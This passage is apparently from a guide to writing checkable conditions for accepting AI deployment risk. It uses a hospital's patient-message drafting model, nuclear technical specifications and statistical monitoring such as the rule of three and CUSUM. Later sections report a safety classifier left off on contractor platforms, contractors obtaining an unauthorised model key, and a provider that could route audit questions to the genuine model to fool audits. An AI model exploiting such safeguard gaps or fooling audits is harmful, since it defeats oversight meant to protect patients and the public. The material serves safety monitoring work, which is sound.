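| Scale | The model writes no more than 45,000 drafts a month | By machine |
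| Outside world | Treatment guidelines have not changed in ways that make the drafts unsafe | By judgement |
| State of knowledge | No new evidence puts the risk above the range in the record | By judgement |
| Time | The acceptance has not expired | By machine |

Growth in scale is easy to overlook because it can increase harm even when the system works as well as before. If the hospital network bought more clinics and doubled its volume to 80,000 drafts a month, then with the same model and equally careful nurses, about ten dangerous messages a year would reach patients instead of five.

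Conditions about what people have learned about the system are the hardest to write. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also has to write them for the tables of triggers in its risk reports. The NRC has made one such condition measurable. Engineers predict how reactive a reactor's core will be, and operators compare the prediction with measurements. If the two differ by more than a set margin, staff have seven days to re-evaluate the core design and the safety analysis and to determine whether the reactor can keep running. A large difference means that the engineers understand the core less well than they thought, even though it may not be dangerous in itself.

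The hospital could do something similar with the share of drafts that nurses send unedited. If the share was 10% in the pilot and later reaches 30%, the drafts may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped reading them. Either way, the estimate in the acceptance record is out of date, and someone should find out why the share rose.

### The hospital's acceptance record

The chief medical officer's finished record might begin like this:

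- Risk: a patient receives a message, drafted by the model and approved by a nurse, that contains a dangerous dose or wrongly reassures someone who needs urgent care.
- Best estimate: five such messages a year.
- Highest rate the conditions allow: 48 a year if nurses miss 1 in 10 dangerous drafts, or 192 if they miss 40%.
- Accepted by: the chief medical officer, on 12 January 2027.
- Default: if something fails that this record does not cover, the portal manager switches drafting off within an hour.

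The five conditions follow:

| Condition | Data and interval | Owner | If it fails | If data are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 is dangerous | Physicians from outside the project read 3,000 random drafts every three months | Patient safety officer | After one dangerous draft, they read 2,000 more within a week. After a second, drafting goes off within four hours | No result ten days after the due date counts as failure |
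| A nurse opens every draft before the portal sends it | Portal log, for every message | Director of nursing | The portal blocks the message. If one gets through, drafting goes off in that clinic within an hour | No log entry means unopened |
| The model version matches this record | Identifier attached to every draft | Head of IT | The portal hides the draft at once and nurses write their own replies | No identifier means a different version |
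| Every patient is 18 or older | Date of birth, for every message, plus a monthly reading of 200 messages | Portal manager | The portal hides the draft. If the reading finds a child's case, the manager corrects the screening within two working days or switches drafting off | No date of birth means a child |
| The acceptance has not expired | Server clock | Chief medical officer | Drafting goes off at noon on 12 July 2027 | No new signature means it has expired |

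The limit in the first condition is ten times the hospital's best estimate because checking a stricter limit would take too long. At a minute per draft, reading 3,000 drafts takes 50 hours, and reading the 30,000 clean drafts needed to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 500 hours. Under the looser limit, every condition could hold while 48 dangerous messages a year reached patients. The chief medical officer is accepting that risk, and if 48 is too many for her, she should pay for more reading or limit the tool to fewer clinics.

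The first condition is also slow to reveal a problem. If the share of dangerous drafts rose to 1 in 200 the day after a clean sample, about 60 dangerous messages would reach patients in the three months before the next sample. The condition on the model version helps because it immediately detects a model change, which is one likely cause of such a rise.

The record has no condition about the vendor's urgent-message filter, because the vendor has supplied no test results and the estimate doesn't assume that the filter reduces risk. The record also drops the earlier condition that the model handles only routine messages, because the physicians' sample covers all the model's drafts, urgent or not. If the chief medical officer later relies on the filter to justify a lower estimate, she will need to add a sixth condition covering the filter.

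Two of the conditions are easier to check than the facts they stand for. A parent can write about a child from their own account, which will show an adult's date of birth. The monthly reading of 200 messages out of 40,000 is meant to find such cases but will miss most of them. A nurse can also open a draft without reading it. The record sets no limit on the miss rate because the hospital cannot yet measure it, which is the main reason for the short expiry.

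### Rewriting vague conditions

The three phrases below could appear in almost any AI policy, and they leave a lot undecided. Each rewrite is one of several the hospital could choose.

| Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| "Adequate oversight" | No nurse approves more than 40 drafts in an hour. The portal counts approvals and gives a nurse who reaches 40 no more drafts until the hour ends. The director of nursing reviews the counts every Friday, and if nurses have reached the limit more than 20 times that week, she adds staff or removes a clinic within five working days. If the counter stops, so does drafting. |
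| "No significant change" | The model identifier, the hospital's instructions to the model, the filter settings and the list of clinics match the copies filed with the acceptance record. A script compares them every night for the head of IT. Any difference that the chief medical officer has not accepted in advance switches drafting off by 8 a.m., and so does a failed comparison. |
| "Monitored regularly" | By noon every Monday, the patient safety officer reads the past week's complaints and incident reports about portal replies and records how many involved a dangerous message. If there are two in a month, the chief medical officer reviews the tool within three working days. If there is no entry by noon on Tuesday, she does the same. |

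"Significant" is the hardest word to replace. A small edit to the model's instructions can have a large effect, and nobody can reliably tell whether an edit is significant before testing it. The rewritten condition therefore treats every difference as a change, but the chief medical officer can exempt harmless ones beforehand. She will probably exempt too few at first, which is annoying but safe.

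Replacing "adequate oversight" with a limit of 40 drafts an hour, or an average of 90 seconds each, loses some of the original meaning because the limit is a crude substitute for attention. An experienced nurse might safely approve 50 simple drafts in an hour, while a tired one might miss a wrong dose after ten. But the limit does rule out approving hundreds of drafts an hour unread, which someone could defend as "adequate" if the tool had caused no known harm.

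### Precise limits and judgement

People can satisfy a precise limit without achieving its purpose. The NRC acknowledges this in an example where a plant has seven days to repair equipment for one safety function and 72 hours for another. If each set of equipment kept breaking just as operators finished repairing the other, they could meet every deadline and still run the reactor indefinitely without ever having everything in working order. The NRC therefore requires a separate limit on the total time.

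How a quantity is measured matters as much as the limit set on it. After weeks of hot weather, Millstone's operator expected the water from Long Island Sound to pass the 75°F limit at about five in the afternoon on 10 August 2012. *Millstone Power Station Unit 2* (2012) describes an emergency change that the NRC approved that day. The limit stayed at 75°F, but staff could normally average several thermometers instead of using the highest reading, to "reduce uncertainty and regain margin". The change was defensible despite its timing, because averaging several readings of the same water is ordinary engineering practice and the NRC checked the calculations first. A hospital that redefined "dangerous draft" the day before a sample was due would have a much weaker defence, particularly if nobody outside the project had reviewed the new definition.

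The extra margin lasted about a day. On the evening of 11 August, the water passed 74.9°F, the highest reading at which operators could be sure of meeting the limit. *Millstone Unit 2 UHS*, an NRC inspector's update from the site (Ambrosini, 2012), reports that operators began shutting down after midnight, then paused at about 65% power when conditions changed. The water passed the limit again at 8:30 that morning, and the plant reached hot standby at 1:46 p.m., 44 minutes before the deadline.

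The reactor stayed off for nearly two weeks, according to Connecticut Public (2014). Less than two years later, the NRC raised the limit to 80°F after finding that the safety equipment would still work. One could conclude that the old limit was too strict and the shutdown unnecessary.

But nobody had established that in August 2012. Raising the limit took about a year from the application. Dominion Nuclear Connecticut's *Supplement to License Amendment Request for Changes to Technical Specification 3/4.7.11* (2013) shows that the NRC wanted the heat loads, flow rates and blocked tubes of the safety equipment that the sea water cools. If the specification had only called for "sufficiently cool" water, operators would have had to guess, on a Saturday night in a heatwave, whether they could keep running a plant that supplied half of Connecticut's electricity, though they might well have been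 right to keep it running.

A precise limit can therefore be useful even if it is wrong, because people have to produce evidence before relaxing it. A vague condition doesn't require this, because someone can always argue that oversight was adequate or that a change was not significant.

Judgement is still necessary, and the NRC's rule on core reactivity is a sensible model for when to use it. If measured reactivity differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, staff must reconsider the safety analysis and decide what the difference means. If they do not finish in time, the reactor goes to hot standby. The hospital could treat a jump in unedited drafts the same way. The jump would not prove that nurses had stopped reading the drafts, but the director of nursing would have to find out within a week whether they had, or drafting would stop.

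Recording why each limit exists also helps. According to the eCFR, American plants must submit a summary of the reasons for their technical specifications, although those reasons do not become part of the specifications. If the hospital had recorded that it set the age condition because it tested the model only on messages about adults, a nurse who saw a draft about a four-year-old would know something was wrong, even though the account holder was 36.

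## Checking whether a condition still holds

If a nurse happens to notice a draft about a four-year-old, the hospital has found the lapse by luck, and other nurses may already have approved a hundred like it. The checks in the acceptance record exist so that the hospital doesn't depend on luck. But any check can miss a lapse, find it late or raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. The chief medical officer can work out beforehand roughly how often each will happen. If she doesn't, she won't know whether six months without an alarm means that the drafts are safe or that the check is too weak to catch a lapse.

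### Continuous, periodic and event-driven checks

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) sorts safety measurements by when new data arrive: continuously, after an event such as a major software release, or at infrequent reviews.

Continuous checks suit conditions that can fail suddenly and that software can check, such as the version identifier, the patient's date of birth and the monthly number of drafts. Each check takes almost no effort, so the hospital can check every draft.

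Periodic checks suit conditions that need human judgement. Only someone with clinical training can tell whether a draft is dangerous, and physicians can't read 40,000 drafts a month, so they review a sample at intervals. A January sample with no dangerous drafts is weaker evidence about the drafts in March. Herd and Heinemann suggest gradually increasing the stated uncertainty until new data arrive.

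Event-driven checks suit conditions that depend on outside news, such as a revised dosing guideline or a notice from the vendor. They work only if somebody notices the event, so the hospital can add an infrequent periodic check as a backup. For example, a pharmacist could look for changed guidelines on the first of each month, even if nobody has reported any.

### What 3,000 clean drafts prove

The record's first condition is that fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 is dangerous, and physicians check it by reading 3,000 random drafts every three months. If the true share of dangerous drafts is *p*, the chance that *n* random drafts are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

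$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. With 3,000 clean drafts, the limit is almost exactly 1 in 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming that their keyhole operations had no deaths or complications.

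If the physicians find one dangerous draft, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so they need about 4,700 drafts in total to support the same claim. Under the record, they therefore read 2,000 more. This second look also gives a bad tool another chance to pass. If exactly 1 in 1,000 drafts is dangerous, the tool passes 7% of the time instead of 5%.

The condition will sometimes shut off drafting even if the share really is 1 in 10,000, as the hospital estimated. About one in four samples will contain a dangerous draft, and after the extra reading, drafting will be shut off in 8% of quarters. The chance of at least one unnecessary shutdown over four quarters is 27%. The chief medical officer should know this before she signs, because otherwise she may loosen the condition the first time it fails.

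*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that multiplying several rule-of-three upper limits compounds their pessimism, so the result is more cautious than "95%" suggests. The record's figure of 192 dangerous messages a year is useful as an upper limit but would be misleading as a forecast, because it similarly combines the highest permitted share of dangerous drafts with a high miss rate.

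### False alarms and detection delay

Three months is a long time to wait for a sample. Suppose physicians instead read 500 drafts a month and raise an alarm if any is dangerous. If the share of dangerous drafts rises to 3 in 1,000, the chance of an alarm in a given month is

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{500} = 0.78$$

That seems good for about eight hours of reading. But at 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit, the same alarm sounds with probability

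$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{500} = 0.22$$

The hospital would get a false alarm every four or five months on average, with a 95% chance of at least one a year. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may not hurry to investigate the next alarm.

Waiting for two dangerous drafts before raising the alarm cuts the monthly false-alarm rate to 3%, but it also cuts the chance of detecting the worse rate to 44%. A larger sample improves both figures. With 3,000 drafts a month and an alarm at five dangerous drafts, the false-alarm rate is 2% and the detection rate is 95%, though reading them takes 50 hours.

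A *sequential test* is cheaper, because it carries evidence over from one month to the next. The best known is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which applies it to groups of interacting AI agents, gives the score as

$$S_t = \max\{0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t - \mu_0 - \delta\}$$

where *Z* is the new measurement, *μ*₀ its normal average and *δ* an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold. The hospital could use a version simple enough for a whiteboard: add three points for each dangerous draft, subtract two points a month, never go below zero, and raise the alarm at five points. One dangerous draft leaves a single point, which the next clean month wipes out. Two in one month leave four points, and another the following month sets off the alarm.

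The table compares the rules' false alarms when the share stays at 1 in 2,000, and their detection times when the share rises to 3 in 1,000, starting just after a sample.

| Rule | Reading per month | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 drafts a month, alarm at one | 8 hours | 4.5 months | 1.3 months |
| 500 a month, alarm at two | 8 hours | 3 years | 2.3 months |
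| 1,500 every three months, alarm at three | 8 hours | 6 years | 3.6 months |
| 500 a month with CUSUM, alarm at five points | 8 hours | 7 years | 2.8 months |
| 3,000 a month, alarm at five | 50 hours | 4.5 years | 1.1 months |

The CUSUM rule and the quarterly rule require the same amount of reading and have similar false-alarm rates, but CUSUM detects the rise more than three weeks sooner. If nurses miss 1 in 10 dangerous drafts, about 12 dangerous messages a month would be reaching patients by then, so the earlier alarm would keep about ten of these messages from reaching patients. Cutting the delay to a month without frequent false alarms would require much more reading.

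A detector can look faster just by raising more false alarms, so *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) sets every detector to the same false-alarm rate before comparing delays. The detectors had to spot where a language model's text starts to go wrong, with delay measured in tokens, the word fragments that models write. A better method of scoring each token shortened the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM shortened it by another 4.5. If that carries over, the hospital would gain more from reviewers who reliably recognise dangerous drafts than from more sophisticated statistics.

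A slow, slight decline can hurt more patients than a sudden collapse that sets off an alarm within days. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM to monitor companies that host openly available models, after each has passed an admission test. The detection delay grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the drop in accuracy, so a drop half as large takes four times as long to detect. It does half as much harm per month, but the total harm before detection doubles. The expiry date at least limits how long such a decline can continue.

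Some monitors adjust their own thresholds as conditions change, and how well this works depends on the data they learn from. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors that predict when a simulated robot is about to fail. With a fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 8% to 23% across sets of tasks. With a threshold that updated after each successful run, the rate was 8% to 9%, but rose to between 19% and 37% when several changes occurred together. When the threshold also updated after failed runs, the monitor flagged only 29% of failing runs on one set of tasks, instead of 94%, because it had learned to treat failure as normal.

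The director of nursing could make the same mistake by comparing the share of unedited drafts with last month's figure instead of the pilot's. A slow rise would then never look unusual.

### When correct answers are scarce

Health care has little practice in checking AI tools after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper describes existing monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive.

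They propose testing in two stages. The hospital would first look for changes in the data, such as a different mix of patients or a new guideline that makes yesterday's correct answer wrong. If it found one, it would test whether the model's performance had dropped from its original level, *M*₀, to a new level, *M*₁, by more than a tolerance *τ*:

$$H_0: M_0 - M_1 \le \tau \qquad\qquad H_1: M_0 - M_1 > \tau$$

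Staging the tests saves effort because a script can detect a new mix of messages without a physician judging any drafts. But the right answers can change while the messages look exactly as before, so the script can't replace the sample. Dolin and colleagues also limit their proposal to predictive models, such as risk scores, and exclude language models.

Unlike the hospital's first condition, the second test assumes that performance is fine unless the data prove otherwise. A hospital with few expert judgements could mistake the lack of an alarm for evidence that performance is fine.

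Averages can also hide a problem in a small group, as Dolin and colleagues point out. If dialysis patients send 1% of the messages, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of theirs. Even if all 30 drafts are clean, the danger rate in that group could still be nearly 10%. The hospital would have to sample those patients separately, or exclude them until it has.

### Checking that the model is the same

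The record's third condition relies on an identifier that the vendor attaches to each draft. That identifier could stay the same even if the vendor edits its hidden instructions or swaps in a compressed copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that companies serving large models have a financial reason to use smaller or compressed versions.

Several research groups have worked out how a customer could detect from outside that a model has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model's parameters are the same as at the start or that they differ, and tries to keep both errors and cost low. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. These vary slightly between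 requests even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compare averages. Each request generates only one token. They found that this method could detect a single step of further training at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods.

Such a test could run every hour, but only if the vendor lets customers see the probabilities. The rank-based test needs only answers from the service. For each prompt, the auditor takes one answer from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model, then scores them all and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly. The hospital couldn't do this with a closed model, since it would have no trusted copy to compare it with.

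None of these tests shows whether the new model is more dangerous than the old one. A test that can detect a single training step will also flag many harmless changes, so an alarm should lead to a trial on stored messages, as in the hospital's plan for approved updates. Such a test would still have detected the overnight swap that the identifier missed.

### How long a lapse lasts

The time that patients spend exposed to a lapse depends on more than how often someone looks. Let *I* be the interval between checks, *q* the chance that one check catches the lapse, *L* the lag before the result reaches someone who can act, and *R* the time that person takes. If the lapse is equally likely to start at any time, then

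$$\text{average exposure} = I\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right) + L + R$$

With a check that always works, the first term is half the interval.

If the share of dangerous drafts jumped to 1 in 200, the quarterly sample would almost certainly detect it. The record allows ten days for the result and four hours to switch drafting off, so patients would be exposed for about 56 days on average and 101 days at worst. In the worst case, about 60 dangerous messages would reach patients before the sample, and another six or seven during the wait for the result.

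Moving from quarterly to monthly samples would save 30 days on average, provided each sample was still large enough to reveal the problem. Moving from monthly to weekly would save only another 12. Cutting the reporting lag from ten days to two would save eight days without anyone reading an extra draft, and the hospital should probably do that before it pays for weekly samples. Reporting delays also affect continuous checks. A script may detect a missing identifier within a minute, but if it only e-mails someone on a two-week holiday, the exposure could last two weeks.

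### How conditions combine

An acceptance is valid only while all its conditions hold. Suppose a longer record has twelve conditions, each with a 98% chance of holding for a year, and that they fail independently. The chance that all twelve hold is

$$0.98^{12} = 0.78$$

So the acceptance has a 22% chance of lapsing during the year, even though each condition looks dependable. For a 95% chance that all the conditions hold for the year, each would need a 99.6% chance of holding, or about one failure in 230 years, and few things in a hospital are that reliable. The practical response is to expect some lapses each year and make them short.

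Failures often share a cause, and then the multiplication is wrong. A portal upgrade could disable the log of opened drafts, drop the version identifier and stop the age screening in one night. If all twelve conditions always failed together, the chance of a lapse in the year would be 2% rather than 22%. If no two ever failed in the same year, it would be 24%. Shared causes therefore make lapses rarer, but each lapse removes several protections at once.

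That matters when one safeguard is supposed to back up another. If two safeguards are each out of action 2% of the time and fail independently, both are out for 0.04% of the time, or about three and a half hours a year. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, both are out for

$$0.1 \times 0.02 + (0.9 \times 0.02)^2 = 0.23\%$$

of the time, or about 20 hours a year. Even a modest overlap makes the joint failure nearly six times as likely.

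A single cause can also make both a condition and its check fail. In a bad flu season, nurses may skim drafts and physicians may postpone their sample because both groups are short of time. For each condition, the hospital should list what could make both the condition and its check fail, and move one of them to a different system or group of staff.

### Safety performance indicators

Makers of self-driving cars have gone further than most in connecting measurements to the claims that depend on them. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman, the standard's principal author, and Aaron Kane define an SPI as a metric, based on measurement, with a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold,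 the claim is false and the safety case needs repair.

A metric is an SPI only if it has a threshold and tests a safety claim. Smooth cornering, for example, pleases passengers, but it isn't the basis for an SPI if none of the developer's safety claims depend on it, which may be the case. By this definition, the hospital's first condition contains an SPI, but the share of unedited drafts won't be one until someone sets a limit and names the claim it tests.

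An SPI measures a whole fleet's record, unlike a monitor that stops a single car. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. One incident doesn't show that the fleet has exceeded its budget, because a fleet that is exactly on budget has a 63% chance of at least one incident in that distance. It has only a 2% chance of four or more. Someone has to look at the whole fleet's history to tell whether it is over budget, just as the hospital has to look at thousands of drafts.

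*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes what the UL 4600 standard requires. *Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, and *leading* indicators are meant to warn of it. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. At the hospital, where the earlier estimate was one death or permanent disability in ten years, such cases would be far too rare to reveal a trend. UL 4600 also recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with the harm that followed, and it requires developers to record which version of the product each measurement came from. If the hospital pooled samples from two versions of its model, it could not tell how either version performed.

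Ratiu and colleagues stress that a failed indicator shows the claim is false, but the claim can also be false when the indicator looks fine, for example if nurses open drafts without reading them.

### Dynamic safety cases

Engineers finish a traditional safety case before approval. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the accompanying attitude that engineers shouldn't update its argument often, and that if they have to change it after the system enters service, it was invalid to begin with. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) had already proposed an alternative, the *dynamic safety case*, in which engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor those points in operation, analyse the data and respond by changing the system or the argument. Researchers have since adapted the idea to frontier AI.

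Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show how operational data could change a risk estimate. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with a camera and a neural network. One safeguard disengages the network when it performs badly. It works in 24 of 32 flight tests, so they estimate its reliability at 75%. After deployment, operators let the aircraft drift further before the safeguard acts, to save time on the runway. It then fails in 4 of 10 cases, judged by the original requirement. The new estimate is

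$$\frac{24 + 6}{32 + 10} = 71\%$$

In their risk model, the chance of leaving the side of the runway rises by half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, but the risk category stays "Low". When the operators also delay emergency braking, the chance reaches 24 in 100,000, about 15 times the approved level. This could happen without any aircraft having left the runway.

The figures are illustrative, but the pattern is common and is known as *practical drift*. People relax one safeguard after another for sensible reasons, and the lack of accidents seems to prove them right. Denney and Pai detect this drift by continuing to count failures against the original requirement, since fewer of those cases would count as failures under the relaxed one. Tracking the ratio also reveals a change that the broad risk category doesn't show.

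Combining old and new evidence can hide a recent problem when most of the evidence is old. Suppose the hospital starts with 3,000 clean test drafts and then finds two dangerous drafts among the first 500 in use. The pooled rate is 1 in 1,750, comfortably within the limit, but the rate in use is 1 in 250.

Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from this kind of averaging. They divide operation into short windows and count the observations that satisfy an indicator (*r*) and those that violate it (*s*). Each window yields three numbers that add up to one:

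$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

Ten good observations give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. If two of the ten are violations, belief falls to 0.67 and disbelief is 0.17. Each good observation raises belief in the safety claim slightly, while a violation immediately shifts some belief to disbelief. In a simulator test on software that detects traffic cones, confidence dropped at each violation and recovered slowly. But the simulator has a record of where every cone is. A real car has no such record, and a hospital has no record of which of its unread drafts are dangerous.

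Software can also write parts of the safety argument itself. In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), the safety argument for an underwater vehicle leaves gaps that the vehicle's controller fills with new evidence each time it reconfigures the vehicle.

### A trial on a working service

Trials outside a simulator are rare. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (Kuramitsu, 2015) reports one that lasted two years. It used an *assurance case*, which is like a safety case but can cover other properties. This one covered the reliability of ASPEN, a website where university students did programming exercises. ASPEN's owner, developer, operator and one instructor shared the assurance case, and all of them could revise it or object to one another's claims. They revised it 40 times, and it grew from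 4 elements to 134.

It didn't prevent a serious failure. The servers crashed in the middle of a class, and the operator suspected a software bug. The developer did find some bugs, which sent them in the wrong direction. It took the operator three weeks to discover that traffic had grown faster than the servers could handle. The assurance case was based on 100 students working from home, with no more than five online at once, but 40 had logged on together in a classroom. It also included an untested claim that the operator could add capacity when necessary.

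In the hospital's terms, a condition about use had stopped holding without anyone noticing. The assumption was in the document and the operator had a monitoring tool, but for three weeks nobody connected the crash with the assumption. Once the operator found the cause, it added servers for the classroom. Writing down a condition and monitoring the system are therefore not enough unless an alarm points to the condition that has failed.

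The trial was small, had no comparison group, and involved a service that couldn't hurt anyone. Kuramitsu, who owned the service, cautions against drawing firm conclusions from a single case. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) still describe practical applications of dynamic safety cases as scarce.

Self-driving companies may have the most experience with checking conditions, but they have mainly published their methods. Aurora's safety case framework includes a claim that the company measures and analyses safety performance indicators (SPIs) and uses them to monitor safety. In August 2026 its competitor Zoox published a framework that covers how engineers decide whether a software update is safe to deploy, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Outsiders would learn more from a list of failed indicators and what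 the company changed after each failure.

### Checking the check

The rule of three has so far rested on a generous assumption, that physicians recognise every dangerous draft they read. If they catch only a share *c* of them, the upper limit after a clean sample becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n \times c}$$

In the PC Med Project's simulation, physicians sent roughly 40% of the flawed drafts unedited. If the hospital's reviewers missed the same share, 3,000 apparently clean drafts would support a limit of only 1 in 600, and the first condition would fail. Reviewers who are looking for errors probably miss fewer than busy physicians answering messages, but the hospital would be guessing if it assumed so.

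It can find out by planting drafts with known errors in the pile. If the reviewers catch all 60 planted drafts, the rule of three puts their miss rate below about 5%, and reading 160 more ordinary drafts compensates for misses at that rate. The planted drafts have to look like the rest. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* raises the same concern about audits that use specially constructed questions, because a dishonest provider could recognise those questions and send them to the genuine model while sending everything else to a cheaper one.

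Planted drafts would also let the hospital measure the nurses' miss rate, which it can't put a limit on from its record alone. The portal would have to block these drafts from reaching patients even if a nurse approved them. If nurses approved 20 out of 200, the hospital could put the miss rate between about 6% and 15%, which is precise enough to tell 10% from 40%. But 200 planted drafts a quarter would far outnumber the dozen or so real dangerous ones, so nurses would see errors more often and might read more carefully. The measured rate might then hold only while the planting continued.

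Missing data need a separate alarm, because a count of zero can mean either that there were no failures or that the counter is broken. The portal sends about 1,300 messages a day, so the log should contain about 1,300 openings, and a separate script can compare the two totals. If the urgent-message filter normally catches 20 messages a day and one day catches none, it has almost certainly stopped working.

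The checkers should also be independent of the people they check. An outside inspector is the most independent, but an employee who doesn't report to the project's manager can still be useful. The hospital has chosen physicians from outside the project for this reason.

In Kuramitsu's trial, independent review achieved little when the reviewers lacked expertise. The operator, an engineer with more than ten years' experience, raised nine objections to the developer's claims, and that review led to ten revisions. When the instructor and the owner reviewed the operator's own claims, they trusted them, and only two revisions followed. One of the claims they accepted was the untested one about adding capacity. A patient representative on the hospital's review panel would probably trust the head of IT's description of the version check in the same way.

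Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators for the whole system of checks, called *meta-SPIs*, but had not yet tried them. One detects harm that occurs while every lower-level indicator is satisfied. Another detects new violations of an indicator that occur before staff have finished analysing the last ones, a sign that the team can't keep up. A third detects violations that continue after the response meant to stop them. The hospital could adopt the first straight away. If a patient reports a dangerous dose while all five conditions appear to hold, the patient safety officer should find out whether it was one of the five messages a year that the chief medical officer accepted, or whether the record lacks a condition that would have caught it.

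## How conditions lapse without anyone noticing

Each of the hospital's five conditions has a check and an owner, but one could still lapse unnoticed. Organisations with far more money and staff have relied for months or years on conditions that no longer held. The cases below come from AI development, spaceflight, military aviation and drug regulation. A simple check would have exposed most of these lapses early, and in several cases somebody had already written the problem down.

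### A safeguard that covers only part of the system

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that read conversations with its Claude models and block any that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August.

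*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the lapse to a software flag intended only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and logging, so if a contractor asked for help with a pathogen, the request went through and no reviewer heard about it.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Anthropic concluded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker, and that such a person could probably have been hired to test the models' defences. Most contractors could type whatever they liked. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an unauthorised key to Anthropic's models.

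Because there were no logs, Anthropic had to review the stored conversations. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the humans had written during the eleven months, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from people paid to attack the models. Reviewers found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62.

This is fairly reassuring, although it depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises a dangerous request. Anthropic also argues that a model could give meaningful help with a weapon only over weeks of repeated use, which would make an attacker easier to find. Suppose an attacker needed 20 dangerous conversations and the scan had only a 50% chance of catching each one. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 20 would be about 1 in a million. But an attacker who knew how to disguise one request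 could probably disguise the rest.

In February 2026, nine months into the gap, Anthropic had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low" in an earlier report on the catastrophic risks of its models. In August it changed that past rating to "low". (It also raised its current rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.) The February rating for chemical and biological weapons was already too favourable when Anthropic published it, so the correction doesn't mean that the danger grew afterwards. An outsider could not have spotted the mistake, because the February assessment did not cover the contractor platforms, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on yage.ai.

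A simple count would have exposed the gap within about a week. Leaving out Anthropic's own teams, the later scan found 440 high-risk transcripts in roughly 335 days. If they arrived at a steady rate, the chance of a week with none would be

$$e^{-7 \times 440/335} = e^{-9.2} \approx 1 \text{ in } 10{,}000$$

The real classifiers would have flagged a somewhat different set, and paid attackers may work in bursts, but a week without a single flag should have led someone to ask why by June 2025. The count would have to cover the contractor platforms separately, because a few missing flags a day would hardly show in a total for all of Anthropic's traffic.

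The yage.ai commentary suggests regularly sending the system a message it should block. Such a test would have failed on the first day if someone had sent the message through the contractor platforms. To make sure of that, Anthropic needed a list of every way people could reach its models and a test message for each. The hospital should likewise test the filter in every clinic, because a filter that is off in one of ten clinics will still pass any test run in the other nine.

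Anthropic was most concerned that it might have other gaps like this one, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed. The same report gives some evidence for this concern. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of Claude's training data had not worked for several model generations, and nobody had noticed.

### An assumption that nobody tested

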